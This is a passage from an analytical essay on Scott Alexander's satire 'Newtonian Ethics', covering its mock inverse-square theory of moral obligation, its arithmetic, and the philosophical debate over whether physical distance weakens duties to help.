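# Newtonian Ethics: Scott Alexander's satire of moral obligation that fades with distance

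## What the essay says and how its calculations work

*Newtonian Ethics* is a short satirical essay that Scott Alexander published on 17 May 2013 on Slate Star Codex, a blog he had started three months earlier. Alexander, whose full name is Scott Alexander Siskind, is a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. Since 2021 he has written the blog's successor, Astral Codex Ten. The essay's narrator proposes, in a serious tone, that morality is a form of gravity. On this theory, the obligation to help people weakens with the square of their distance, so there is almost no obligation to help someone far enough away. The narrator then does some calculations and finds that most people already behave as the theory predicts.

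The essay mocks the habit of caring less about people because they are far away. Peter Singer (1972) had made a well-known argument against this habit long before 2013 in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, written while nine million refugees from East Bengal were in desperate need. He started from the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also offered a milder version, that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter little beside a child's death. Singer wrote that, under this principle, it makes no moral difference whether the person he can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away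 whose name he will never know.

### From a pun to an inverse square law

The narrator notes that people call a charity "a force for good" and credit an argument with "great moral force", and asks which physical force they mean. The narrator's answer is gravity, because sentencing guidelines refer to the "gravity" of an offence, immoral people are "fallen", sin is a "weight" on the soul, and societies suffer moral "collapse". The narrator infers that morality and gravity may be one thing, as electricity and magnetism are, and adds in parentheses that the argument from common usage is never wrong. One reader, Creutzer, had doubts about this argument because the pun fails in many other languages, but enjoyed the result anyway.

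Gravity obeys an inverse square law, so its force falls to a quarter when distance doubles and to a hundredth when distance grows tenfold. If morality is gravity, obligation should weaken with distance in the same way, and the narrator sets out to check whether it does.

The narrator's test case is a Congolese village of a hundred people. Ninety-nine are starving and covered in infected sores because they lack soap and clean water. The hundredth has a two-storey house, three cars, two laptops and a plasma television, and refuses to give his neighbours anything because they are "not his problem". His house stands ten metres from the nearest hovel, and the narrator calls his conduct monstrous. The narrator then moves the same man ten thousand kilometres away to New York, where his refusal counts as entirely normal. People would find a New Yorker who thought too much about the Congo a bit odd,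 and might tell him to care more about his friends and family.

The narrator calls this completely rational because moral force falls with the square of distance. Ten thousand kilometres is a million times ten metres, so each villager's moral force on the man in New York is a trillionth of what it was. Singer's two distances have a similar ratio, about 1.8 million to one. The essay does not mention Singer, so the similarity may be a coincidence, although Alexander returned to the subject of drowning children in *More Drowning Children* (2025).

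In Newton's formula, the attraction between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The narrator keeps the distance but leaves out the masses, and a reader named Evan Guiney asked what the moral counterpart of mass could be. Guiney suggested the helper's wealth or power multiplied by the other person's suffering, and another reader suggested strength of preference. The choice affects the arithmetic, which doesn't weight people consistently. The narrator counts every person in the village calculation as one unit, rich or starving, but in a later example gives a poor person's need ten times the weight of a comfortable person's.

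### The charity figures

A trillionth is too small to compare with anything people do. The 99 villagers together would count as about one ten-billionth of a person, and a New Yorker with an average income who gave in that proportion would owe them a small fraction of a cent a year. So the narrator replaces the village with the continent, without mentioning the change. A billion Africans at a trillionth each come to one thousandth. The narrator compares this with the New Yorker, the one person at zero distance, and concludes that obligations to the Congo are a tenth of one percent as important as obligations to oneself.

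The narrator then offers an "experimental" confirmation, using a 2005 article's figure of $10.7 billion for annual private American giving overseas. Divided among the 281,421,906 people in the 2000 census, that is $38.02 per person, or 0.107 percent of the average 2005 income of $35,242. The predicted figure was 0.1 percent. The narrator puts the error at about 24 cents and says the so-called social sciences never produce a match like that.

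The division by population is correct, but the stated error of 24 cents is wrong. A tenth of a percent of $35,242 is $35.24, which is $2.78 less than $38.02. That gap is more than ten times the stated one. The 24 cents may have come from the cents in $35.24. Two smaller problems are that the share should round to 0.108 percent and that the prediction appears in the text as ".0100".

The thousandth has a worse fault. The trillion came from comparing ten thousand kilometres with ten metres, so the thousandth measures a billion Africans against one person ten metres away, but the New Yorker is at zero distance from herself. At zero distance an inverse square law gives an infinite force, which makes everyone else's claims negligible by comparison. An anonymous reader raised this almost at once. Nick Barrowman answered that gravitational force is defined only for distances above zero, so the theory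 could at most rank our obligations to other people. Alejandro suggested a fix from physics, treating people as extended bodies like planets, because the field inside a planet is finite everywhere. Alexander himself answered that "at those distances, quantum effects take over".

The narrator's next example suggests a different reference distance, because it places the self one metre from the money in its own pocket. If one metre is the reference distance, the Congo is ten million times that far from New York, and a billion Africans together carry the moral weight of one hundred-thousandth of a person. The predicted gift then drops from $35.24 to 35 cents. The impressive match therefore depends on the ten metres between a rich man's house and a hovel, a number that Alexander made up for the story.

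The result also depends on which estimate of giving one uses. *U.S. Assistance for Global Development*, a brief for the general public from the Center for Global Development, gives almost the same total as the essay, about $10.6 billion a year, but puts it at $36 per American. The difference comes mostly from population, since the narrator divides giving from around 2005 by a census from 2000. The correction helps the theory, because $36 is only 76 cents above the prediction. Other estimates fit less well. For 2004, the State Department's Bureau of Public Affairs, in *The United States and International Development* (2006), counted at least $6.8 billion in donations from American organisations to developing countries. It also quoted a Hudson Institute estimate of $24.2 billion for all private assistance and warned that comprehensive data were scarce. Using the essay's population and income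 figures, those totals are 0.07 and 0.24 percent of income.

Recent figures fall in between. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) puts gifts for international affairs at $33.02 billion, and the website Mappr reports an average income of $76,393 from Bureau of Economic Analysis data. Across some 340 million Americans, the gifts come to about $97 each, or 0.13 percent of income. The comparison is rough because the giving category differs slightly from the one Alexander used and his prediction used a round figure of a billion Africans.

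Even a perfect match would not be evidence that obligation falls with the square of distance, because any exponent can fit a single data point if the reference distance can be chosen freely. The prediction has the form N × (r₀/r)ⁿ, where N is the number of distant people, r their distance, r₀ the reference distance and n the exponent. For a billion people at ten thousand kilometres, the result is one thousandth with an exponent of 2 and a reference distance of ten metres, with an exponent of 3 and one kilometre, or with an exponent of 1 and a hundredth of a millimetre.

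A reader named Alex raised a similar problem based on physics. Gravity weakens with the square of distance because it spreads over the surface of a sphere, whose area grows with the square of the radius. Alex noted that humans live on a two-dimensional surface, where an influence would spread along a circle and weaken only in proportion to distance. Alex wanted a larger data set to decide between the two laws. If the ten metres is kept but distances are not squared, a billion Africans outweigh the New Yorker a thousand to one.

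### The beggar on the pavement

The narrator then asks how far from a beggar you must walk so that you need not feel bad about giving her nothing. The narrator assumes that an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to her as to you. The money is in your pocket, about a metre from your brain. If you pass right beside her, it is also about a metre from her, so the distances are equal and her claim is ten times as strong as yours.

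As you move away, her claim falls with the square of the distance, while yours stays constant. At a distance of d metres, the ratio of her claim to yours is 10/d².

| Distance from the beggar | Her claim relative to yours | Who keeps the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 10 | the beggar |
| 2 m | 2.5 | the beggar |
| 3 m | 1.1 | the beggar |
| 3.16 m (√10) | 1 | a tie |
| 4 m | 0.625 | you |

These sums are correct. At four metres your claim is 1/0.625, or 1.6 times hers, which the narrator calls a comfortable margin of safety. The narrator therefore says that, "ignoring air resistance", you may keep to the far edge of a pavement at least four metres wide, but must cross the street if the pavement is narrower or the beggar sits in the middle. This advice is more cautious than necessary because the narrator tries only whole metres. The two claims are equal at about 3.2 metres, so a pavement 3.5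 metres wide would be enough.

Army1987 suggested an easier escape, which was to keep the wallet in a breast pocket. If the money is w metres from your brain, the break-even distance is w times √10, so halving w from one metre to half a metre reduces the safe distance to about 1.6 metres. Army1987 also deduced that short people must be stingier than tall ones, since their wallets are nearer their brains. Alexander replied that this explains why dwarves are greedy and why leprechauns guard their gold.

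The beggar example is also inconsistent with the charity calculation, though no commenter mentioned this. In the beggar example, each dollar goes to whoever has the stronger claim, whereas in the charity calculation the weaker claim still gets a share of income in proportion to its strength. Under the beggar rule, Americans should send nothing overseas, because a claim one thousandth as strong is still weaker after a tenfold allowance for need. If the charity calculation included the same allowance, the predicted gift would rise from $35 to $352.

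It is hard to tell how much of this Alexander planned. The air resistance and the boast about physics are obviously jokes. Another reader, Charlie, took the broken mathematics as part of the fun, remarking ironically that the arguments almost seemed to flow from a desired conclusion. But the 24 cents may simply be a mistake, and nobody mentioned it in the 46 comments, including Alexander in his replies.

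### Prediction and justification

Rob Bensinger lists the essay first in the "Doing Good" part of *The Library of Scott Alexandria* (2015), his reading list for newcomers to Alexander's work. He describes it as "Satirizing moral parochialism and sloppy systematizations of ethics."

Alexander attacks moral parochialism, the tendency to treat the people around us as the ones who count, by giving it a formula. Few people would say that a starving villager matters a trillion times less to a New Yorker, yet many find the New Yorker's indifference unremarkable. The beggar example is more uncomfortable because readers may have crossed a street to escape the same sense of obligation. If distance removed the duty, stepping aside would be a perfectly good way to discharge it. A reader called Joe asked whether people should feel guilty about resisting moral gravity this way, and was told to stick to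 an equipotential, a line along which the pull stays constant.

The essay satirizes sloppy systematizing as well as indifference to the poor. Its narrator takes a word with two meanings, a law borrowed from another science and one statistic that roughly fits, and treats them as a theory of ethics. This method would be just as ridiculous if it led to a generous conclusion. The bad arithmetic helps the satire, whether or not Alexander intended it, because the narrator never checks a result that comes out as hoped.

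One of the essay's two claims is about behaviour. The narrator says that the inverse square law correctly predicts most people's moral actions, which has some truth as a loose description. The philosopher Colin McGinn makes the same comparison seriously in *Moral Distance*, where he writes that morality "operates like gravity" and weakens with distance, though he warns against reading distance as only physical separation. Alexander's readers offered counterexamples to the strict version. Mary gave nothing to beggars, because she suspected the money would go on drugs, but sent money overseas. Another commenter asked how a fetus weighing a few grams could draw protesters across borders. Doug S. observed that social and physical distance do not always coincide.

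The other claim is that the behaviour is rational, which the narrator supports only with an analogy. A child who throws a ball has a gut feeling for how long it will stay up, and in the same way people who have never heard of moral gravity apply it correctly. But the child's feeling is right because it matches the ball's real trajectory, whereas moral gut feelings are the only evidence for the law of moral gravity, so the law cannot be used to show that they are right. Even a formula that predicted charitable giving to the cent would not show whether people ought to give more. McGinn leaves that question open for his own version. Singer had made the point in 1972, when he wrote that nearness may make us more likely to help someone but does not show that we ought to.

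Alexander's last paragraph turns the mock theory into a reductio, an argument that refutes a view by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. The narrator writes that most human moral behaviour makes sense only on inverse square assumptions, and that without them our everyday moral reasoning would be "ridiculous indeed". Nobody accepts those assumptions, so the reader is left to conclude that everyday moral reasoning is ridiculous. After Alexander mentioned that the theory came out of a discussion of ethics in an infinite universe, one reader wondered whether he meant it seriously, and another pointed out that the post was tagged as satire.

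The refutation is weakest at the word "except", because it works only if nothing besides distance could make the ordinary judgments reasonable, and the village story does not establish that. When the rich man moves to New York, he gets farther away, but he also stops being a neighbour, no longer sees the sores, and can't walk ten metres to hand someone a bar of soap.

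## Does physical distance itself weaken a duty to help?

*Newtonian Ethics* never sets out its argument in plain form, but the beggar passage supplies most of it. Without the joke, the reductio has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If distance as such weakens a duty to help, then walking away from a person in need weakens the duty to help her.
2. Crossing the street does not weaken anyone's duty to a beggar.
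3. So distance as such does not weaken a duty to help.

Distance itself means physical separation alone, with relationship, knowledge, ability to help and the sacrifice required all equal. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

### Crossing the street

The beggar is a weak example for the second premise, because some people think they owe beggars nothing at any distance. If they are right, there is no duty for distance to weaken. Singer's drowning child is a better test. A passer-by who backs ten metres away from the pond still has a duty to rescue the child.

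Even there, the duty obviously has not disappeared, but the premise says that it has not weakened at all, and nobody could notice a tiny weakening. If a stranger's claim halved with every thousand kilometres, crossing a ten-metre street would reduce it by about 0.0007 percent, but at ten thousand kilometres it would be down to about a thousandth. The inverse square law leads to absurd advice about beggars because it falls so steeply over the first few metres. A more gradual decline would avoid this and still leave the New Yorker owing each Congolese villager very little.

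A defender of distance could also say that we owe more to anyone within a certain zone, such as shouting distance, no matter where in that zone they are. Both pavements lie inside it, so the first premise is false for short walks. But the zone must end somewhere, and a person standing just inside the edge could shed a duty by taking one step back. If the edge were blurred, they could still shed the duty by walking farther.

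Another reply is that walking away does not cancel a duty someone already has. A debtor who moves to another city still owes the money. If coming close to someone in need likewise creates a duty, leaving cannot undo it. But this reply only covers people who have already come close. It implies that someone who spots the beggar from the end of the road and turns down a side street has no duty to help, yet that person seems no better than someone who crosses the road at the last moment.

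Perhaps both are wrong because of the evasion. Dodging a person to avoid facing her claim is callous even if the claim is weak, and our discomfort about crossing the street may be a response to that motive. If so, the discomfort does not support the second premise. We can check this by removing the motive. Imagine two people on the far pavement who can see the beggar equally well. One crossed to avoid her, and the other always walks there for the shade. If they have the same duty to help, evasion is not the whole explanation. If the beggar were instead a drowning child, it would be hard to believe that the person who walks there for the shade had any less of a duty to help.

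So the reductio works against the inverse square law and any other rule on which a few steps make a large difference. It also means that nobody can use the width of a road as an excuse for doing nothing. It does not apply to the New Yorker, who is a million times farther from the villagers than the rich man was and did not move to New York to escape them.

If moving away weakens a duty, as the first premise holds, moving closer should strengthen it. The philosopher Anna Hartford points out that if physical distance counts, the countries nearest to refugees have the greatest obligation to them, though they may not be the countries most able to help. She connects this with the dangerous journeys that refugees make to get close enough to strengthen their claims.

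### Singer's argument from impartiality

Singer thought that ignoring distance needed little defence. In 1972 he argued that anyone who accepts a principle such as impartiality, universalizability or equality must not give people less help just because they live far away.

The principles on that list differ in strength. Impartiality, in the sense that equal interests count equally whoever has them and wherever they are, rules out a discount for distance. But a defender of distance will reject the "wherever" in that definition. Universalizability, the requirement that a moral judgement apply to everyone in relevantly similar circumstances, is easier to accept but doesn't rule out the discount. The rule "help the people nearest to you first" is universal, since it mentions no particular person and applies to Bengalis as much as to Londoners. It still favours the near, so Singer needs the stronger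 principle of impartiality.

He did allow that location could matter indirectly. We may be better placed to judge what a nearby person needs and to provide it, which would be a reason to help those near us first. He thought this might once have justified more concern for the poor of one's own town than for famine victims in India. Distance matters here only because it affects how likely a person's effort is to help the one in need.

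Singer argued that by the early 1970s, instant communication and swift transport had removed this reason. Experts stationed in famine-prone areas by relief organisations could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal "almost as effectively" as a donor could get it to someone on the same block. The "almost" leaves local help a small advantage, which will vary between emergencies. Singer (2004) accepted this in *Outsiders*, writing that distance may affect how certain we can be that help reaches the right person and does any good.

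In the same chapter Singer remarked that, as far as he was aware, no one had disputed his claim about distance itself. His critics had argued instead that we owe more to family, neighbours and fellow citizens. But the remark was already out of date. The philosopher Frances Kamm had discussed whether distance alters our obligations in *Rescue and Harm* (1999), a response to a book by Peter Unger, and then in a separate article, *Does Distance Matter Morally to the Duty to Rescue?* (2000). Igneski replied in the same journal with *Distance, Determinacy and the Duty to Aid* (2001). Kamm also has a chapter on distance in the same volume as Singer's. Singer may have drafted his chapter some years before it was published, because he writes of racism's part in the worst crimes of "our century".

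### Kamm's equalized cases

Kamm compares equalized cases, pairs of imagined situations that differ only in the feature she is testing. The pond and the Bengal famine differ in more than distance. The passer-by at the pond is the only possible rescuer, sees the child, and can complete the rescue in minutes, while the famine donor is one of millions, doesn't see the people in need, and has to trust an organisation to spend the money well. If we judge the two cases differently, any of these differences could be the reason.

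In Kamm's Near Alone case, a traveller in a foreign country walks past a pond where many children are drowning. No one else sees them, and the traveller can save one by putting $500 into a machine that will scoop the child out. In Far Alone, the children are drowning in a distant part of the same country. Only the traveller knows about them, and again $500 in a machine will save one. The cost, the certainty of success and the absence of other helpers are the same in both cases, and none of the children is the traveller's compatriot. Kamm judges that the duty is stronger in Near Alone and concludes that distance as such can matter.

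Comparing pairs of cases is better at showing that distance sometimes matters than at showing that it never does. Two cases that differed only in distance but carried different duties to help would refute Singer, whereas a pair with equal duties would not refute Kamm, because distance could still matter in other cases.

Kamm explains the difference by appealing to the agent's own point of view. According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, a short teaching page, she starts from the fact that what is close "looms larger" for a human being than what is far away. In her view, morality permits us to act from this perspective, but if we do, we acquire strong duties to aid those near us. On this reading, people who are permitted to put their own projects first because those projects are close to them must also take on the needs that are close to them.

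This would explain why nearness could create duties, not just temptations. But looming probably does not track physical distance. A neighbour dying behind a closed door may loom less than a stranger on television, and it would be odd if seeing the stranger on television strengthened the duty to help them.

Kamm also thinks that philosophers have described the problem of distance too narrowly. On what she calls the Standard View, the question is whether we have a stronger duty to aid strangers who are physically near us just because they are near. The question covers only aid to strangers, since nobody supposes that the duty not to harm strangers, or to keep promises, is stronger at close range. Kamm (2004) points out in *The new problem of distance in morality* that the Standard View considers only the distance between the helper and the victim, although a helper can be near or far from other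 things too.

A helper may be close to a threat but far from its victim, like someone standing beside a cracked dam whose water will drown a person many miles downstream. The helper's means, such as money or equipment, may also be close to a victim when the helper is not. If these distances count too, nearness could matter morally without making the duty to a near stranger stronger than the duty to a far one, because the far stranger may be close to the helper's boat or bank account. The beggar calculation in *Newtonian Ethics* measures distance this way, starting from the money in the walker's pocket.

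One objection to Kamm draws on the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who distinguishes several roles that a feature can play in explaining a moral reason. A feature can count in favour of an action, enable something else to count in favour, or strengthen an existing reason. For example, the fact that a child is drowning counts in favour of a rescue, and the rescuer's ability to swim enables that fact to count. According to the objection, nearness cannot be relevant in the way Kamm thinks it is, and her method does not reveal whatever relevance it has.

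It seems clear that nearness alone is not a reason to help, because we have no reason to help a person who stands beside us and needs nothing. If nearness only enables a reason, by putting us in a position to act, then a machine that works at any distance makes it irrelevant. If nearness strengthens a reason, then a far child's need counts for less even when the machine works perfectly, and Singer is wrong. Even if we judge Near Alone and Far Alone differently, we can't infer from that which role nearness plays, or whether our judgment is sound.

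Readers may also be unable to treat the near and far cases as equal. In real life, distant rescues are less certain, and people know less about them. A reader who accepts that the distant machine is infallible may still feel some of the doubt that a real machine would deserve. The reader would then report a weaker duty because of doubt, not distance.

### The experiments of Nagel and Waldmann

The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tested whether distance seems to weaken a duty to help because people farther away are less able to help. In one experiment, participants read about a thief who was about to rob someone in a public square. Two bystanders had noticed, one right next to the victim and the other on the opposite side of the square. When the bystanders could warn the victim only by walking over, participants judged the near one to be more obligated than the far one. When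 both could warn the victim equally effectively by text message, the difference in judged obligation disappeared.

This left open Kamm's suggestion about the location of a helper's means. Nagel and Waldmann (2013) tested it in two further online experiments, reported in *Spatial Distance, Availability of Means, and Moral Obligation Judgments*. In the first, 183 British participants read about a person drowning in a canal. Two men stood some way back from the water on opposite sides, and each could run to the edge and hold out a stick. Each man's stick lay either at the water's edge or beside him, in which case he would have to carry it. The researchers varied the stick's usefulness separately from its location, making a stick at the edge either sturdy or brittle and a stick beside the man either light or very heavy.

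That makes four kinds of helper, and each participant rated two of them. They rated how strongly each man should risk his own life to attempt the rescue, on a scale from 1 to 6. When the two men differed only in where their sticks lay, the ratings did not reliably differ. When they differed only in their chance of success, participants assigned the more effective man a stronger obligation, by 0.64 standard deviations. When the two factors conflicted, participants assigned a stronger obligation to the man with the distant but useful stick than to the man with the near but useless one, by 0.81 standard deviations.

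The second experiment used larger distances and a more ordinary kind of help. Its 212 British participants read about two Britons who could each give £10 by online banking to save Haitian children from a deadly disease. The money was in a bank either in Haiti or in Britain. The experiment also varied personal involvement. Either the donor had chosen a Haitian bank and the branch where the money stayed, or an international bank had moved the money there in search of profit. The help was highly effective in every version. The location of the money again had no measurable effect of its own. Personal involvement did have an effect, but only when participants were not comparing an involved donor with an uninvolved one.

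One result is harder to interpret. Participants rated a donor who had chosen to keep money in Haiti as more obligated than a donor whose money an international bank had happened to move to Britain. Yet neither location nor involvement had made a difference when it alone was varied in side-by-side comparisons. Nagel and Waldmann argue that distance itself cannot be responsible, because it had no effect in the other conditions. That is reasonable, but one would also expect this result if nearness mattered only in combination with something else. And with around thirty people in most conditions, the experiments could have missed a small effect.

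None of these experiments reproduces Near Alone and Far Alone. Kamm's traveller is the only person who can help, whereas each of these stories has two potential helpers. The bystanders in the square are only a short walk apart, so both may count as near on a zone view. The canal story is about whether someone should risk his life, a far greater sacrifice than the $500 in Kamm's cases. The Haitian story is the closest to Kamm's claim about means, and its results go against her.

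### What such data can show

A survey would not trouble Kamm much. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007) she tells readers to consider their own judgements about cases instead of polling everyone's, because she thinks one person accomplishes more by analysing her own judgements carefully. Alastair Norcross replies in *Frances Kamm and the Metaphysics of Morality* that philosophers should hesitate if they discover that almost nobody shares the judgements their argument depends on. He adds that well-conducted surveys can also cast doubt on the reliability of whole types of intuition.

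The Göttingen results give some support to that second point. Participants cared about efficacy when they compared a more effective helper with a less effective one, but hardly at all when both helpers they saw were equally effective. Involvement showed the opposite pattern. If presentation changes judgements this much, a philosopher who compares two cases side by side, as Kamm does, may get a different answer from one who considers each alone.

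The data therefore help us judge how far to trust an intuition that distance matters, but they do not settle whether it does, because most people could be wrong. In *Outsiders*, Singer argues that the popularity of an intuition is no evidence that it is justified, since some of our moral responses helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and others come from our particular culture. He can use this argument to dismiss a feeling that nearness matters, because for most of human history people could help only those nearby. By the same standard, he cannot cite the finding that British participants ignore distance as evidence that they are right to.

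### The robot surgeon and the video portal

Alexander returned to physical distance in March 2025 with two cases in which technology separates it from things that usually go with it. In one, a surgeon uses a robot to operate on a patient in China. The surgeon would plainly be wrong to leave halfway through on the grounds that the patient is thousands of kilometres away.

This is a good counterexample to a general law of moral gravity, but it changes much more than distance. The surgeon has taken on the patient, who now depends on the surgeon alone, and leaving the operation unfinished would do harm as well as withhold help. Kamm accepts that duties to keep promises and avoid harm do not weaken with distance, so the case does not count against her view. A fairer test would involve a surgeon with no prior connection to the patient, who could help with the same skill and the same burden either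 in the next room or through the robot. If the duty was equally strong either way, that would be evidence against Kamm.

The other case uses the video portal between New York and Dublin, a live link through which passers-by in each city can see one another. If someone in Dublin collapsed in front of the camera, a New Yorker would see that particular person, whereas a donor never sees the famine victims. But the New Yorker could not physically help, and people on the Dublin street could act faster, so the New Yorker could do less than if the person had collapsed nearby.

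Suppose a button on the New York side of the portal could summon an ambulance for the victim in Dublin, and nobody else was around. Walking past without pressing it would seem about as bad as ignoring a person who had collapsed across the road. Kamm could answer that the portal makes the victim conspicuous and so brings her near in the sense that matters. But nearness would then depend on what a person can see and do, and the five thousand kilometres of ocean would be irrelevant.

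## Effective altruism and the case for putting nearby people first

If distance makes no difference to a duty, a donor in New York needs another way to choose between a local food bank and a clinic in the Congo. Effective altruists compare results, using evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources.

The argument for giving abroad depends on more than the claim that distance doesn't matter morally. Someone who agreed with Singer about distance could still give to the local food bank, because people near and far would be equally eligible for help. The argument also requires the factual premise that the same sum does much more good in some places than in others, and the moral premise that if two gifts cost the donor the same, she ought to make the one that does more good.

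The beggar passage in *Newtonian Ethics* comes close to both effective altruism and the case for putting nearby people first, because its narrator gives the dollar to whoever has the stronger claim and counts the beggar's need tenfold. If a starving Congolese villager's need counts a hundredfold, the villager's claim under the inverse square law, with one metre as the reference distance, is a trillionth of the narrator's own. Without the law, the villager's claim is ten times the beggar's, and the narrator should pass the beggar and send the dollar to the Congo.

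Comparing results is also different from looking for charities with low overheads, because a charity with no office costs can still spend its money on something that hardly helps. In a 2024 blog discussion of effective altruism, a commenter, Alex SL, objected that nobody has ever disagreed with preferring a charity that spends 90 percent of donations on its cause. Another commenter, GG, replied that GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, tries to measure what the spending achieves, and that it had endorsed mosquito nets because they provide so many years of healthy life per dollar.

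### The essay's place in the movement

Alexander's satire has a modest place in effective altruist reading. Bensinger advises newcomers to read *The Library of Scott Alexandria* from the top. His section on doing good lists the satire just before *Efficient Charity*, so they read the satire before the direct advice. Five years later, Richard Ngo (2020) included it in *EA reading list* among eleven Alexander pieces on effective altruism. Both men recommend the essay without building an argument on it.

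In a comment under Ngo's list, Ardenlk thought that effective altruists should occasionally stop and ask whether a project is really the best use of $2,000, when the same money given to the Against Malaria Foundation could save a life with high confidence. The $2,000 is the commenter's round number from 2020, not a GiveWell estimate.

Effective altruists have also used arguments much like the beggar passage. *The Drowning Child Argument Is Simply Correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a child drowning inside a plane, whom someone can save by paying to press a button. The reason to press it doesn't seem to weaken as the plane flies away. A plane travels far enough to test a slow decline, which crossing the street could not do. If the child's claim on us halved with every thousand kilometres, it would halve about every 67 minutes on a plane flying away at 900 kilometres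 an hour, even though the button would work as well as ever. A defender of distance could again compare the duty to a debt. But if the plane were flying towards us, it would be strange to wait until it came closer before paying to save the child.

### How much to give, and where

Komponisto, one of the essay's first readers, rejected arguments implying that one should drop everything for famine relief. Such arguments made komponisto feel like a lion who has "realized" that he should be a vegetarian. Komponisto concluded that utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, was either wrong or a "basilisk" (an idea that harms whoever takes it in), and probably both.

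Another reader, orthonormal, drew a more limited conclusion from the same reasoning. Orthonormal admitted to being mostly selfish and to caring more about close friends than about strangers, but thought that whatever share of income one gives away, say 10 percent, should do as much good as possible. On this view, people's partiality may limit how much they give, but it should not affect where they give it.

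The lion comparison works against a demand to give up everything, since a lion can't live on grass. But it is a weak objection to orthonormal's 10 percent, because most people on an average American income could survive giving that much. Giving 10 percent would still be a large change, since 10 percent of the income figure in Alexander's essay is $3,524, more than ninety times the $38.02 that his narrator says the average American gave overseas.

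Singer could ask why impartiality should apply only to the charity budget, since a child's death is no less bad when the money that would prevent it is in the other 90 percent. Orthonormal's position depends on people being permitted to give extra weight to their own lives and friends. Anyone who accepts that can hold the position consistently, and it removes much of the conflict between effective altruism and family life, because school fees don't come out of the charity budget. People can still disagree about how to spend that budget, for example whether it may go to the hospice that nursed the donor's mother.

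Other critics doubt that distant giving does as much good as its supporters believe. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, argues that the pond fits immediate duties but is a bad model for world poverty. Donors and recipients are separated by borders and very different institutions, and the rules that connect rich and poor countries help cause the gap in wealth, yet no individual can change those rules alone. He notes that South Korea went from poverty to wealth within a generation, and doubts that foreign charity was a main cause. He also repeats the philosopher Leif Wenar's worry that aid predictably benefits people with careers in aid while distorting local incentives and power in ways that hurt the poorest.

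These are serious objections to the simple view that a donation saves a child's life, but they are about how effective donations are, and they give a donor no reason to prefer the food bank. If Schliesser is right, she may do more good by supporting freer trade or better institutions than by buying nets, but those reforms would also benefit people far away. Schliesser himself sees no reason to criticise people who give to GiveWell. He quotes Richard Pettigrew's reply to Wenar that most wealth is far from most poverty, so encouraging people to give locally would abandon those in greatest need.

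### A child abroad

The strongest case for putting some people first rests on relationships rather than distance. When a daughter moves from the next room to a city ten thousand kilometres away, her parents' duties to her do not shrink to a trillionth of what they were, as moral gravity would imply. If she falls ill there, they may owe her more than before, because she has nobody else. A stranger who sits down next to them on a bus does not gain a daughter's claim on them. Partiality, which gives some people more weight because of one's relationship to them, therefore conflicts with moral gravity as sharply as Singer's impartiality does.

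Defenders of partiality hold that a relationship is itself a reason to put someone first. If a father could save only one of two drowning children, and one was his daughter, he could save her without first working out which rescue would do more good. On this view, tossing a coin would be fair to both children, but it would neglect what he owes his daughter as her father.

This is a good answer to the "except" in Alexander's last paragraph. Everyday moral reasoning can make sense without an inverse square law if it follows relationships, and the New Yorker's acquaintances are giving that kind of advice when they tell him to care more about friends and family. But relationships don't justify all of the ordinary judgments in the essay. If the rich man had moved into the Congolese village yesterday and knew nobody there, refusing his neighbours a bar of soap would still seem monstrous. And even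 a very strong duty to one's children doesn't settle what to do with money they don't need.

### Moral gravity in earnest

Three hundred years before Alexander's satire, the philosopher George Berkeley seriously compared human affection with gravity. In *Bishop Berkeley's Essay on Moral Attraction*, Barnes reprints the main part of the 1713 text and calls the attempt to explain society by physics "very crude and elementary" but interesting for its time.

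Berkeley thought that a principle like gravitation draws minds together into families, friendships, clubs and communities. Just as bodies of equal mass attract each other most strongly when they are closest, he thought people attract each other most strongly, other things being equal, when they are "most nearly related". Unlike Alexander's narrator, he held mass constant in his comparison. He likened private passions to the planets' own motion, which keeps the planets from falling together into one lump.

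Berkeley's examples show that he did not mean physical distance. Two Englishmen who meet in Rome or Constantinople soon become friendly, and Europeans in China or Japan seek one another out. If we met someone from China on Jupiter or Saturn, we would treat him as a near relation. He would be no more like us there than on Earth, but the people who usually attract us more strongly would be absent, so we would notice a weaker attraction that was there all along. Berkeley concluded that an "imperceptible chain" links each of us to every other human being, and that we have a duty to cherish and improve our social inclinations for the good of mankind. He extended this concern to distant nations and to people not yet born.

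In 1725, Francis Hutcheson also compared universal benevolence to gravitation, which may reach every body in the universe but grows stronger as bodies get closer and is strongest when they touch (*The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good*, modern-English edition, 2011). He thought this was a good arrangement because there are so many people that nobody can be of much use to most of them. If we cared equally about everyone, the many claims on us would hopelessly distract us, or our goodwill would be useless because we could neither understand nor promote the interests of so many people. Hutcheson says nature has therefore made us respond more warmly to people who do good to us and our friends. The prospect of gratitude also encourages benefactors, since strangers would feel less warmly toward them.

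Neither man proposes a formula for duty. Hutcheson discusses how to compute the morality of actions elsewhere in the book, but his gravity passage describes how affection varies and what good this variation does. He uses "nearness" mostly to mean friendship, acquaintance, neighbourhood and partnership.

Part of his reason depends on conditions that have changed. A merchant in the 1720s could not find out which villages on another continent had malaria, let alone send them nets. A donor today can do both through an organisation, as Singer argued about Bengal, and to that extent goodwill towards distant multitudes is no longer useless. The point about distraction holds up better, because nobody can attend personally to a billion people. But a donor can keep her affection for the people around her and let a charity evaluator choose among strangers, much as orthonormal suggested. The loss of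 gratitude is harder to make up for. A neighbour can complain about the wrong kind of help, but a distant recipient may have no way to tell the donor that a project failed.

### The dispute over ordo amoris

In January 2025 a version of this question became a political argument about immigration. J. D. Vance, the US vice president and a convert to Catholicism, told Fox News that people should love their family first, then their neighbour, community and fellow citizens, and only after that "focus and prioritize the rest of the world" (Associated Press, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), he was defending the administration's immigration crackdown with *ordo amoris*, the order of love, a concept from medieval Catholic theology.

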